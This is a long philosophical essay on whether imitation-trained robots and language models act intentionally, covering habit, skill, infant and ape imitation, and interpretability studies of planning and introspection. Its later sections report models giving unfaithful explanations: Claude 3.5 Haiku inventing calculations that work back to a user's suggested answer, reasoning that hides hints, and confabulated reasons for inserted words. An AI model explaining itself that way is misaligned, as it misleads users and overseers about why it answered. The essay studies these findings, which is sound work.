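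One proposed test for behaviour that came from training uses a "told copy", which is the same model before that training, with the whole training history in its prompt. If the told copy also gives up the worthless reward, reading about the training has the same effect as undergoing it.

That would be a bigger problem for someone studying human compulsion in a machine than for someone testing whether a choice depends on its expected result. Suppose an experimenter randomly pairs 20 levers with 20 new foods. There are about 2.4 × 10^18 possible pairings, so hardly any can have appeared in the training text. The model reads which lever brings which food, then reads that one food has gone bad, and avoids the lever that brings it. It may have learned to do this from text about sensible people, but it can only get this new case right by combining what the lever brings with what that food is now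 worth. Combining the two in this way distinguishes the recalculating system from the one with stored values.

Heyes and Dickinson made a similar point about animals. Evolution has fitted animals to their normal surroundings, so their behaviour will look rational there even if no beliefs lie behind it. The way to find out whether beliefs are involved is to change the surroundings. Training on recordings fits version B to the recorded situations in much the same way. We therefore learn very little from how it handles a crate that appears in a hundred recordings, and more from how it handles a robot vacuum cleaner stuck in the doorway, which no demonstrator faced.

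Two doubts remain after this reply. The first is that the model might be working out what a person who wanted good food would do, without wanting anything itself. The lever experiment can't exclude this, because the calculation would be the same either way. The second is that, on Butlin's account, a mimic lacks the right history however well it performs.

The other doubt is about what failing these tests shows. People sometimes fail them, so a good imitator of people should too. A man whose office has moved from the third floor to the fifth may still press 3 in the lift when he is tired. A language model writing his story might represent that the third floor is now useless to him and still have him press 3, because that is what he would do. Judged by its output, the model has a habit. Only an examination of its internals could show whether it also has an accurate forecast of where the lift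 will take him.

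## Human habit, skill and imitation

A driver brakes when a traffic light turns red. A fire commander recognises a type of fire and gives an order without considering any other. A newcomer at a ceremony stands up because everyone else is standing. None of them compares the results of different acts, yet all three seem to act on purpose. If intention required that comparison, much of what people do in a day would be unintentional. But people also blink and yawn in response to what they see, so we need to know which feature of braking is missing from blinking, and whether the behaviour of a machine that copies people could have that feature too.

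### How fire commanders decide

In *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 fire officers, who had 23 years of experience on average, about 32 difficult incidents. The researchers identified 156 decision points, moments when an officer could have done something else. At 127 of these, the officer recognised the situation as a familiar kind and did what that kind normally calls for. Officers compared options at only 18, eight of which came from an oil fire that took a week to contain and that officers mostly discussed in groups. At the other 11, officers had to invent something. The officers estimated that they settled 132 of the 156 in under a minute.

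The exact share is uncertain because the officers were recalling past events and nobody formally checked whether two coders would classify a decision the same way. Officers usually couldn't name an alternative to what they did, so the interviewers sometimes suggested one that only a novice would try. But the interviewers asked about deliberation first and turned to other descriptions only when they found none.

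Recognising a type of fire gave the officers goals and expectations as well as an order to give. At a plastics factory, one commander aimed his hoses at the source of the smoke and waited for the smoke to turn whitish, which takes 30 to 60 seconds if the water is hitting the fire. It stayed dark, so he concluded that the fire was burning further inside. In another incident, an officer sprayed what looked like the heart of a house fire, but the water had little effect, and the room was very hot and strangely quiet. He didn't understand what was happening, but he ordered everyone out. The floor collapsed within a minute, because the real fire was in the basement. He credited a "sixth sense", while Klein and colleagues infer that he noticed the fire didn't match the ones he knew.

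That officer couldn't have explained what was wrong with the room, but he knew that he was ordering his crew out and that he wanted them safe. So an action can be intentional even if the agent can't say which cues prompted it.

Some officers also tested an idea in their heads before acting on it. One had to secure a semi-conscious woman dangling from a sign support on a motorway bridge. He imagined putting a standard harness on her, saw that turning her over would be dangerous, and rejected the idea. He considered two more ideas and settled on a fourth in less than a minute, without comparing any of them with each other.

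Version A, the lift robot with a written rule, also recognises a situation and responds at once, but it expects nothing. A robot trained on recordings of fire commanders might redirect its hose when the smoke stays dark because the commanders did so. To do as well as them in the basement fire, it would need to respond to a mismatch that was not in any recording.

### Being ready to intervene

In 1978 the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed that an action, unlike a mere movement, is under the agent's guidance while it happens, whatever caused it. Di Nucci, in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, quotes Frankfurt's example of a driver coasting downhill who likes the car's speed and direction and never touches the controls. The car is still under the driver's guidance, because the driver "was prepared to intervene if necessary" and could have done so fairly effectively.

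This suggests an answer to Bratman's puzzle about the ball that comes without warning. Someone who reaches up to catch it can usually adjust their hand if the ball swerves, or pull back if they see it is a stone, but they can't do much about a blink. The driver at the red light likewise presses harder if the road is wet, and releases the brake if a lorry is about to hit the car from behind.

Di Nucci uses the idea of guidance to argue against theories like Davidson's, which define intentional action by its mental causes. On Di Nucci's view, Davidson's climber, unnerved by his wish to let go, lets go unintentionally because he has lost control of his hand. Adding further conditions on how the wish causes the movement may therefore fail to explain what makes an action intentional. Di Nucci accepts that actions have causes and that beliefs and desires may be among them, but denies that a movement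 is an action because it has the right causes.

This standard is fairly lenient for an imitator, because engineers don't have to find a belief and a desire inside the network. They do have to disturb its behaviour, since its readiness to intervene may never show in normal use. For example, they could knock the robot's arm aside while the doors are closing.

- Version A's motor pushes the arm back to the commanded angle. If the doors start to close anyway, it does nothing more. It guides the position of its arm but not the holding of the door.
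- Version B, which learned from recordings, will recover if it has seen people recover or can generalise from something similar. Training it with an expert's corrections would help, as it did with the car that drifted off the road.
- Version C, which forecasts results, puts the arm back or presses the door-open button, whichever it predicts will keep the doors open.

Corrections alone don't show that an agent is guiding a movement. Frankfurt held that when a person's pupils adjust to the light, a mechanism in the body guides them, not the person. It is harder to separate the mechanism from the agent in a robot. One plausible test is whether the correction depends on the same states that control the rest of the robot's behaviour. The motor that steadies version A's arm would do the same if the arm were holding a door, waving or blocking a fire exit, so its corrections seem more like a pupil's.

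Frankfurt thought that a spider guides its own legs when it walks, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes the spider's walking as purposeful activity, on a different level from intentional action. Di Nucci acknowledges that someone still has to show that guidance is sufficient for agency as well as necessary. *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021) finds the existing versions of the theory problematic and prefers Anscombe's approach. Guidance looks more useful for ruling out twitches and accidents than for showing that the remaining behavior is intentional.

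### Blind habit and skill

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle pointed out that a skilled act and a thoughtless one can look and sound the same. A parrot may squawk "Socrates is mortal" just after someone has stated premises that imply it. A boy thinking about cricket may give the same correct answer to a multiplication problem as one who is working it out.

Ryle contrasted a mountaineer crossing icy rocks in the dark and a high wind with an adult walking along a pavement without minding their steps. The mountaineer tests footholds, prepares for emergencies, tends not to repeat mistakes and keeps using tricks that work. Each performance of a blind habit replicates the one before, but a skilled agent is still learning, and earlier performances change later ones. Drill produces habits by repetition, while training uses criticism and example to develop the pupil's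 own judgement.

Ryle thought a person could be skilled without consulting rules. He described a boy who learns chess without hearing or reading its rules, by watching others and noticing which of his own moves they accept. The boy knows how to play if he normally makes only permitted moves and protests when his opponent makes a forbidden one.

So for Ryle, something that learns from examples can still be intelligent. But the boy also learns from how people respond to his own moves, and behavioural cloning leaves out this feedback. Version B would come closer to Ryle's standard if it corrected itself after a failure, and closer still if it treated another robot's blunder as a blunder. Its network stays fixed once its engineers stop training it. A language model's network is usually fixed during use too, but the model can still learn from failed attempts recorded in its prompt.

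Ryle drew too sharp a contrast between habit and skill. Bermúdez and Felletti (2021), in *Introduction*, a survey of recent work on habit, observe that people pick up a coffee cup slightly differently each time, depending on where it stands, even when they do it entirely from habit. They add that "automatic" covers several properties, such as being fast to trigger, hard to control or independent of goals, that come in degrees and needn't occur together. They favour the philosopher Douskos's distinction, in which habit is a tendency to give a familiar response to a familiar situation, and skill is a capacity to respond in whatever way suits the agent's goals.

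Ryle's distinction is also about intelligence, and an unintelligent act can be intentional. The boy who recites his multiplication tables without calculating is still answering the teacher on purpose.

### Coping without deliberation

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought that experts mostly act without deliberating. His paper *Intelligence Without Representation* describes how a learner driver begins with rules, such as changing to second gear when the speedometer reaches ten miles an hour. With experience, drivers stop consulting the rules and respond directly to the situation. Dreyfus called this absorbed coping, and held that adults share its basic form with infants and animals.

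As evidence, Dreyfus cited the baseball player Chuck Knoblauch, whose throwing fell apart once he began attending to how he threw. He argued that if thought had been guiding the throws, it would be hard to see why thinking about them ruined them. In *The return of the myth of the mental*, he allowed that monitoring oneself helps with learning and solving problems, but said it reduces an expert's performance to competence at best.

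The philosopher John McDowell agreed that experts needn't deliberate, but denied that their skills are therefore separate from reason. Ward (2025), who takes McDowell's side in the philosophical paper *Transformative Embodied Cognition*, argues that what Knoblauch saw gave him a reason to throw in a certain way, and that he could have considered that reason if he had wanted to. On this view, Knoblauch threw well when he let the reason guide him and badly when he stopped to examine it, so his bad throws don't show that the reason was absent from his good ones.

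Ward adds that Dreyfus's view makes it hard to understand how people can judge or describe their own skilled behaviour. If what guides a throw has a form that thought can't use, neither a player nor Dreyfus could learn anything about throwing by reflecting on the experience. Ward's reply depends on the modest claim that people *can* reflect on what guides them. In Ward's example, a person and a dog both leap for a frisbee, and the person could ask whether leaping was a good idea, but the dog probably couldn't.

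Dreyfus's view seems to suit neural networks in one respect, since they respond to whole situations without consulting written rules. But in *System 0*, his brother Stuart Dreyfus says that expert intuition, such as that used in driving on an empty road or commanding a fire crew, develops through long experience together with an awareness of how good each performance was. Version B never had information about how good any performance was. A robot trained by rewards does receive a score, though that score may not amount to awareness.

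McDowell's view requires that whatever guides the robot's arm can also enter into its reasoning. If a colleague tells a passenger holding the door, "She's taking the stairs," the passenger lowers their arm. Engineers could attach a chatbot to version B that watches the camera feed and gives sensible reasons for holding the door. But if the colleague persuaded the chatbot that there was no point, the arm would stay where it was. A single system that both talks and moves could come closer to meeting McDowell's requirement, provided that a change in what it concludes changes what it does.

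This standard fits people who can explain themselves, but dogs and infants fail it. In Butterfill's terms, it concerns action done for reasons, and a dog leaping for a frisbee may still have an unreflective purpose.

### Habits and their reasons

Some human behaviour is more mechanical than an expert's. *An Anscombean Perspective on Habitual Action* (Kalis and Ometto, 2019) retells the story of Soviet soldiers on a secret mission to Cuba who got off their plane and marched away in perfect formation. A cue had triggered a response that defeated their current purpose. The paper also gives the imagined example of someone who goes running every morning at nine and reaches for their running shoes at that time even though they injured their knee the day before.

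Pollard (2002), in *Habits in action*, counts habitual behaviour as action. Pollard describes such behaviour as repeated, automatic in that it involves no deliberating or trying, and something the person is responsible for because it remains under their control. *Explaining Actions With Habits* (2006) gives everyday examples, such as putting the kettle on in the morning, missing a turning by carrying straight on, and biting one's nails. Hornett (2021), in *Familiar Paths*, goes further, arguing that habits can affect the reasons for which a person acts, as well as triggering movements.

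Kalis and Ometto think that habits seem mindless mainly because many philosophers assume that a reason must cause an action, usually through deliberation. One reply is that unconscious beliefs and goals cause habitual actions. Kalis and Ometto object that this reply posits such states exactly where the theory needs them. They also see a tension in it, because defenders of causal theories often require reasons to work through deliberation in order to exclude cases like the climber's, and habits lack deliberation.

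Their alternative relies on Anscombe's question "Why?" A healthy runner who reaches for their running shoes without thinking can answer "I'm going for a run", and a driver can answer "The light's red." If someone had asked the soldiers why they were marching in formation, they might well have replied that they hadn't realised they were. In that case, they would have been intentionally walking away from the plane but not intentionally marching in formation.

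A habit can also serve an aim unrelated to how it began. Bermúdez and Felletti note that people use their driving habits to reach a restaurant they have never visited. They say Pollard's view gives habits a built-in purpose acquired through repetition, but doesn't clearly explain what that purpose consists in. The restaurant case is easier to explain. Changing gear is intentional because it is part of driving to the restaurant, which the driver intends. Engineers could similarly build version B's network into version C as a ready-made skill. Version C would decide that the person should get in, and the copied skill would move the arm. The movement would then be part of an act aimed at a result, even though the robot learned it by pure copying.

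A recent simulation shows how a habit can be under control at one time and not at another. Bao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-Like Agents*, built simulated people who draw on a collection of 571 everyday habits, each stored as a cue and an action. When a cue appears, a language model predicts the results of the habitual act and of several alternatives. Each act then receives the score

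U = w_G × Q + w_H × H

where Q measures how well its predicted results serve the current goal, H is the strength of the habit, and the two weights add up to 1. Stress, exhaustion and mental load shift weight from results to habit. The simulated person performs the act with the highest score.

For the person whose office has moved from the third floor to the fifth, pressing 3 has a habit strength of 0.9 and a result worth 0.1, while pressing 5 has a habit strength of 0 and a result worth 0.9.

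| | Weight on results | Weight on habit | Score for 3 | Score for 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rested | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.72 |
| Tired | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.29 |

The rested person presses 5 and the tired one presses 3. When the person is tired, the habit alone contributes 0.61 to the score for 3, while an act that isn't habitual can score at most 0.32. So no forecast, however bad, could stop them from pressing 3. By Frankfurt's standard, concern for where the lift goes no longer guides the press. The example shows that a system can run a forecast and still act from blind habit. It isn't evidence about how human brains work, because Bao and colleagues designed the system to produce believable behaviour.

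### The infant and the lamp

The newcomer who stands when everyone else stands is copying, and people copy in several ways. They can copy a movement, as when someone catches a yawn. They can copy a result, using whatever method suits them. And they can copy because they see a reason to, such as not wanting to seem rude.

Suppose the people in version B's recordings often have their arms full and hold the lift door with a hip. A robot that copies the movement swings its base into the gap, while one that copies the result holds the door with its free arm.

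Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2002) showed 14-month-old infants an adult switching on a lamp by bending down and touching it with her forehead. Some infants saw her do this with her hands free on the table, and others saw her do it while holding a blanket around her shoulders with both hands. When the infants got the lamp a week later, 69% of those who had seen free hands used their heads (nine of 13), compared with 21% of those who had seen the blanket (three of 14). The researchers concluded that the infants judged whether the odd method made sense. On this account, the infants took the blanket as the reason the adult had to use her head, and assumed she must have had some other reason when her hands were free.

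Zmyj, Daum and Aschersleben (2009) found a similar difference in 12-month-olds, but not in nine-month-olds, when the adult's hands were physically restrained. Later experiments cast doubt on the original explanation. Paulus and colleagues (2011), including Bekkering from the original team, tested 95 infants in five conditions. They concluded that whether infants copied the movement depended more on whether they could match it to one they could make themselves than on whether it was efficient. An infant who leans forward to touch a lamp needs its hands for support, and the adult with free hands had hers on the table. Beisert and colleagues (2012) suspected that the blanket had distracted the infants. When they changed how noticeable such details were, they got the opposite of what the original explanation predicts.

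So the lamp experiment is weak evidence that infants of this age copy for reasons. Two other studies give better evidence that young children attend to more than movements. Meltzoff (1995) showed 18-month-olds an adult trying and failing to do something, such as pull a toy dumbbell apart. The infants then completed the act about as often as children who had seen it succeed, although they had never seen the movement that works. Carpenter, Akhtar and Tomasello (1998) showed 14- to 18-month-olds pairs of acts, one marked as deliberate by "There!" and the other as accidental by "Whoops!" The infants copied nearly twice as many of the acts marked as deliberate as of those marked as accidental.

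Behavioural cloning treats accidental and deliberate acts alike. If a passenger in the recordings stumbles and blocks the doors by accident, the training rewards version B for reproducing the stumble. A large enough network might learn to tell accidents from deliberate acts because this helps it predict what people do next, but it would still reproduce both.

### Copying useless steps

Older children can look more mechanical than apes when they imitate. Horner and Whiten (2005) showed young chimpanzees and three- to four-year-old children how to get a reward out of a box with a stick. The demonstrator first pushed the stick into a hole in the top, which did nothing useful, and then into a lower hole to reach the reward. With an opaque box, the chimpanzees copied both steps. With a clear box, they could see that the stick only hit a barrier inside the top, and they mostly skipped that step.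 The children copied both steps with either box. In Clay and Tennie (2018), many of 77 children copied visibly useless gestures, but none of 46 bonobos did.

Psychologists disagree about why children over-imitate, or copy steps that serve no purpose. Lyons, Young and Keil (2007) found that children kept copying useless steps even after an adult told them to do only what was necessary. The researchers argued that children automatically assume an adult's deliberate actions are causally important, so watching the adult distorts their idea of how an object works.

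When Kenward, Karlsson and Persson (2011) asked five-year-olds about the useless step, most did not describe it as necessary, although most did describe a comparable useful step that way. Four-year-olds usually left the useless step out if an adult had already done it. These results fit better with children learning that they are *supposed* to do the step than with children believing it is necessary. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2013) found that children protested when a puppet left the step out, especially if the adult had presented the sequence as an activity with its own name. Like Ryle's chess player, these children treated an omission as a mistake.

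The tendency also varies between cultures. Berl and Hewlett (2015) found one of the lowest rates on record among children of the Aka, a hunter-gatherer people in the Central African Republic.

A child can perform a useless step on purpose in order to do the thing properly, so acting intentionally does not seem to mean taking the most efficient route to a result. If it did, the chimpanzees with the clear box would be acting intentionally and the children would not. An AI that copies pointless steps may therefore still be pursuing a goal. That depends on whether it would drop a step that no longer served the goal, as the four-year-olds did when an adult had already done it.

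### What each robot copies

| | A movement | A result | Because it has a reason to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A, written rule | No | No | No |
| Version B, trained on recordings | Yes | Only if its network has come to represent the result | Training doesn't require it |
| Version C, forecasts results | Not as described | Yes, if it learns from watching people that an arm keeps doors open | Yes, if it predicts that copying would help |

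Version A doesn't copy anyone, though its engineer may have written the rule after watching people in lifts. Version C could use version B's recordings to learn what happens when someone blocks a door, and then choose its own way of blocking it.

In *The shared circuits model (SCM)*, Hurley (2008) suggests how copying and choosing could work together in one mind. The basic layer controls movement using feedback from the senses. Further layers predict that feedback, mirror other people's movements and hold back the mirrored movements. A system with all these layers can simulate another person's act without performing it, and so get information about what the act would lead to. Copying then supplies options for deliberation. Hurley proposes how such abilities could be built up, which doesn't show that version B has any layer beyond the first few.

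Version C could also copy an act it doesn't understand. Suppose engineers move it to a building where everybody waits for a second chime before stepping into the lift. Its model contains nothing about chimes, but it might predict that people who use this lift every day have a reason for waiting, and that stepping in early could jam the doors or annoy someone. So it waits too. The newcomer at the ceremony may know just as little about why everyone is standing.

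## Plans and self-knowledge inside the system

People plan much of what they write and do, so a network trained to copy them will predict their next step better if it works out where they are heading, even though the training doesn't require it to plan. For example, someone composing the second line of a rhyming couplet has often chosen the last word before writing the rest. A good predictor of such lines might therefore need to choose the last word early too, and researchers can look inside a network to see whether it does.

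### A rhyme chosen before the line

Researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller assistants, to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Because it produces one token at a time, it could have selected a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

To find out, the researchers trained a stand-in network to reproduce the model's internal workings using features, which are parts that people can interpret more easily. Each feature responds to something recognisable, such as the word "rabbit". The researchers then traced which features contributed to each word. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began writing the second line, and the "rabbit" features also helped produce the word "like" in the middle of that line.

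The researchers tested this explanation by changing the features. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They also injected "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and the model ended the line with the injected word 70% of the time. It usually wrote a line that led up to the word. After a first line about the moon's gentle light, the model originally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

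Altering these features changed both the last word and the words leading to it, so the early activity helps produce those words and doesn't merely predict them. The features work somewhat like a plan in Bratman's sense, which settles an end and leaves the agent to find the means.

However, "green" doesn't rhyme with "light". A poet would normally drop it, because the only point of choosing the last word early was to make the lines rhyme. The injected signal may have been too strong for the model to override. Still, the experiment is better evidence that the planned word controls the line than that the aim of rhyming controls the planned word. The researchers also found planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because the model improvised the rest or because their method missed the plans.

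Claude 3.5 Haiku is an assistant whose training went beyond predicting text, so the result can't show that copying alone produces planning. Results from other models are mixed. *What's the plan?* reports that steering a model's internal activity can change the rhyme it produces in many models. Ma and Rui, in *Where's the Plan?*, studied the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families at more than ten sizes. They could read the coming rhyme from the activity at the line break in all three families, more clearly in larger models, but only Gemma-3-27B relied on that information when it wrote the line.

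These findings are compatible. Steering adds a signal from outside, and a model may follow that signal even if it uses nothing like it when writing normally. Even if researchers can read a rhyme in advance, the model may not have planned it, because the rhyme may have no effect on what the model writes.

### Look-ahead learned by copying

A chess network is a clearer case of an imitator that looks ahead. The engine Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a search program that tries sequences of moves. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. The network processes the board position once and assigns a probability to each legal move.

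Leela's developers had trained this version on records of an earlier version's searches, so it was an imitator, though of a machine. The network also learned to estimate each side's chances of winning, which goes beyond pure behavioural cloning, but it did not learn from rewards for its own moves.

Jenner and colleagues collected 22,500 chess puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version didn't, since these were the most likely to need look-ahead. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, where a black pawn has to take it, and then moves a rook to h4 and gives checkmate. Giving up the knight makes sense only because of the rook move.

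The researchers ran the network on each puzzle and on a slightly altered board where the winning move no longer looked best. They then copied the activity at a single square from the altered run into the original one. Copying the activity at the square where White's second move would land, such as h4, greatly reduced the network's confidence in the right first move. On average, the effect was large enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential of the other squares, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, would have lowered it only to about 37%.

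A small probe could also read White's next move from the network's activity with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a copy of the network with random connections. The researchers found a link that carried information from the later move's square back to the earlier one's. Cutting that one link, out of about 1.5 million of its kind, was enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18% or less in more than a tenth of the puzzles.

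So a network can learn to look ahead by copying the choices of a system that looked ahead. Version B of the lift robot could in principle learn in this way to forecast whether the person with the boxes will get in. Butlin would still say that it was not an agent, because it had learned by copying, but that training would not have prevented it from using forecasts.

Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether the network compares alternatives. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that it does consider several lines and processes positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varies greatly between positions. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines puzzles whose solutions the network "forgets", and attributes the failures to learned preferences that override its look-ahead.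 Finding an accurate forecast doesn't show why the system made a particular move, as with the tired person who presses the button for their old floor.

### Plans learned from reward

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them back, so a box pushed into the wrong corner stays there. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that had learned the game from rewards alone, without a built-in model of what moves do. They counted it as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by their predicted consequences and acted on them.

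The researchers trained probes to predict, from the network's activity at each square, whether the player would later step onto that square and whether it would later push a box off it, including the direction of each move. Drawn as arrows on the board, these predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew from both ends, and some changed course after running into an obstacle. They became more accurate over five turns in which the researchers made the player stand still.

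Bush and colleagues then built levels with a short route and a long one. They changed the network's activity so that it represented the short route as one it would never take and the start of the long route as its next step. The table gives the percentage of levels the network then solved by the long route, alongside the percentage after random changes of similar size.

| Layer altered | Player's route | Random change | Box's route | Random change |
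|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This evidence is much stronger than Arghal and colleagues' evidence that the maps in their maze study caused the model's moves. The evidence that the Sokoban network *evaluates* its plans is weaker, because it rests mostly on examples of routes that appeared and then changed. But the readable plans emerged in training at about the same time as the network began to benefit from extra thinking time. That would be unlikely if the network did not use the plans.

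Planning can therefore come from copying or from reward. The Sokoban network has a plan, revises it and carries it out, which meets most of the requirements in Bratman's account. Anscombe would also require practical knowledge, which is the knowledge people have, without observing themselves, of what they are doing.

### Practical knowledge

Someone can write their name on a blackboard with their eyes shut and know what they are writing, though they might open their eyes and find that the chalk has left no mark. Anscombe thought that an action is intentional only under descriptions the agent knows in this way, without observation.

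Practical knowledge also differs from other knowledge in its relation to the facts. When a passenger holds a lift door, a bystander believes this because it is happening. The passenger's own knowledge helps make it true, because without the thought of holding the door, the passenger would only have an arm in the gap. Anscombe, borrowing a phrase from Thomas Aquinas, called practical knowledge "the cause of what it understands". Velleman develops the same idea in his theory that an intention is a self-fulfilling expectation.

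Not everyone accepts that acting intentionally requires knowing what one is doing. In Davidson's example, a man making ten carbon copies may be doing so intentionally without knowing that he is. Anscombe's account also does not require agents to *say* what they are doing.

For a machine, the requirement suggests looking for a state that represents what the system is doing, doesn't depend on the system reading its own output, and helps produce that output. The "rabbit" features come close, since they are active before the line exists and they shape it. It is less clear that the model *knows* it is going to write "rabbit". A person who knows what they are doing can use that knowledge for other purposes, such as answering a question or noticing that something has gone wrong. A language model can be asked what it is doing, but the Sokoban network has no way to answer questions.

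### A word put in the model's mouth

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a 2025 study from Anthropic, tests whether a model can tell its own answers from answers that someone else inserted. The researchers showed a model a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind. Instead of letting it reply, they inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", as its answer, then asked whether it had meant to say that. Models typically replied that it was an accident.

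The researchers repeated the exchange but added a representation of bread to the model's activity before the inserted answer. They computed this representation by recording the model's activity when someone asked it about bread and subtracting its average activity for other words. The model often accepted "bread" as its own answer and made up a reason why the word had come to mind.

The model seems to compare the answer with what it had been about to say. The text was the same in both cases, so the model can't have decided whether it meant the word just by rereading the conversation. Planting the concept also didn't simply make the model more likely to accept the word, because planting it during the follow-up question did not have a similar effect.

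Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, disowned answers fell most for Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, and less for many other models. Such abilities proved unreliable in a more demanding test in the same study. The researchers told the model that they might inject a thought and asked whether it noticed one. Under the best conditions, Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials. The released assistants reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection. But when the researchers injected a concept and asked only whether Opus 4.1 was experiencing anything unusual, two of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the concept.

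Base models failed the injected-thought test because they reported thoughts nobody had injected at least as often as they correctly named injected ones. Macar, Yang and colleagues likewise found in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* that models detected injected thoughts best when playing the assistant they had been trained to be. Further training may mainly help models report what they already detect. In *Latent Introspection*, a model denied that anyone had injected a concept, although its internal activity contained clear signs of the injection. Giving it accurate information about how AI introspection works raised its sensitivity from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

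Developers can also directly train a model to report its internal states. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes a seven-billion-parameter model that learned to report injected concepts, including ones that had not appeared in its training. Although it learned to report from examples, a correct report of a new concept has to depend on what is going on inside the model.

The bread experiment is evidence that the model meets part of Anscombe's requirement, because its account of what it meant depends on its earlier internal state and not only on its output. But checking an answer against an earlier state is more like remembering an intention than like knowing what one is doing while doing it. A passenger holding a lift door open knows why without having to look inward for an intention and infer the purpose from it.

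The planted concept also played no part in producing the word "bread". The researchers inserted the word themselves, and the model then claimed to have intended it. According to the study, a simple circuit that measures how well an answer fits the model's earlier prediction could explain the result. Such a circuit would be useful for detecting words that users have written into the assistant's responses, and it wouldn't require any general awareness of what the model is thinking.

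### Explanations that don't match the process

Models can also be wrong about how they reached answers they computed themselves. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59 and traced two parallel processes. One estimated the total, and the other worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got this answer, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. People explain addition this way, and the model had learned to explain addition separately from learning to add.

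This is weaker evidence against practical knowledge than it seems. Anscombe's requirement concerns what an agent is doing and why, and the model was right that it was adding 36 and 59. People also generally know very little about the mechanisms that let them act. Someone who catches a ball can rarely say how they judged where it would land.

A second example is more troubling because the model misrepresents *why* it wrote something. The researchers asked it to find the cosine of 23,423, which it can't work out unaided, and multiply the result by 5. The user said they had got 4. The model divided 4 by 5 internally, presented 0.8 as the cosine, and then multiplied it by 5 to get 4. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the model's working changed to match. On a similar problem that needed only the square root of 0.64, it did the calculation and got the right answer whatever the user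 suggested.

The dishonest working looks more purposeful than the honest kind because the model started from the result it was going to reach and worked back to a step that would lead there, as an agent reasons from ends to means. If the model was doing anything on purpose, it was reaching the user's answer, not calculating a cosine. But anyone who relied on the written working to explain why the model wrote 0.8 would get the wrong description of what it was doing.

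Other researchers have tested written reasoning without looking inside the model. Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models example questions in which the correct option was always A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions, and their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. Chen and colleagues (2025) added hints to questions. In cases where the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Newer models may mention such influences more often, but these results show that a plausible account of a model's reasons can't be assumed to be accurate.

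### People who explain choices they did not make

Like split-brain patients, people with intact brains sometimes confabulate, meaning that they sincerely give false explanations. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive one. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it, but on some trials used a conjuring trick to give them the rejected one instead. Participants noticed only 13% of these swaps at the time, and no more than 26% even counting those who later said they had suspected something. Many explained their choice by citing features of the face they had rejected. One mentioned liking earrings, although the woman they had picked wasn't wearing any.

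This effect, known as choice blindness, resembles the model's acceptance of "bread". In both cases someone accepts a choice they didn't make and gives a reason for it. An experiment by Wegner and Wheatley (1999) is even closer to the model's case. Each participant moved a pointer over a picture of small objects together with a partner who was secretly working for the experimenters. On some trials the partner forced the pointer to stop on a particular object, such as a swan. Participants felt more strongly that they had intended the stop if they heard the word "swan" a few seconds before it than if they heard it a second afterwards. Likewise, the planted concept had to come before the inserted answer for the model to accept that answer as its own.

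Johansson's participants pointed to a photograph on purpose and knew they were doing so, so these experiments don't show that people lack intentions. The participants just didn't reliably know why they preferred the photograph or remember which one they had chosen. Anscombe's test allows for this, since someone can act intentionally "for no particular reason". A model that invents a reason for its answer might therefore still have given the answer intentionally.

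But the comparison only removes an objection. Unlike the explanations in these experiments, most everyday explanations people give of what they are doing are borne out by their later behaviour. Someone who says they are going to the kitchen for a glass of water walks to the kitchen, and stops if a friend hands them a glass on the way. To give a model's explanations the same credit, researchers would have to find that those explanations predict what the model does next and what would make it stop.

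### From representations to intentions

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They argue that, on most leading theories of representation, the models at least have internal states that represent the world. One of their examples is a model that researchers trained to predict moves in the board game Othello using only lists of moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. A probe could still read from the model's activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. Like the chess network, this imitator learned more than it was explicitly trained to learn.

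Beliefs and desires also require stable tendencies to act, and Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether AI systems have them. They cite coding agents as evidence in favour, since these agents break a task into steps, write out a plan, follow it and revise it when a test fails. But they also note that users set the agents' goals, that each session starts afresh, and that several layers of training and instructions shape the behaviour without combining into one clear set of priorities. Slight changes in wording can also change what a model does.

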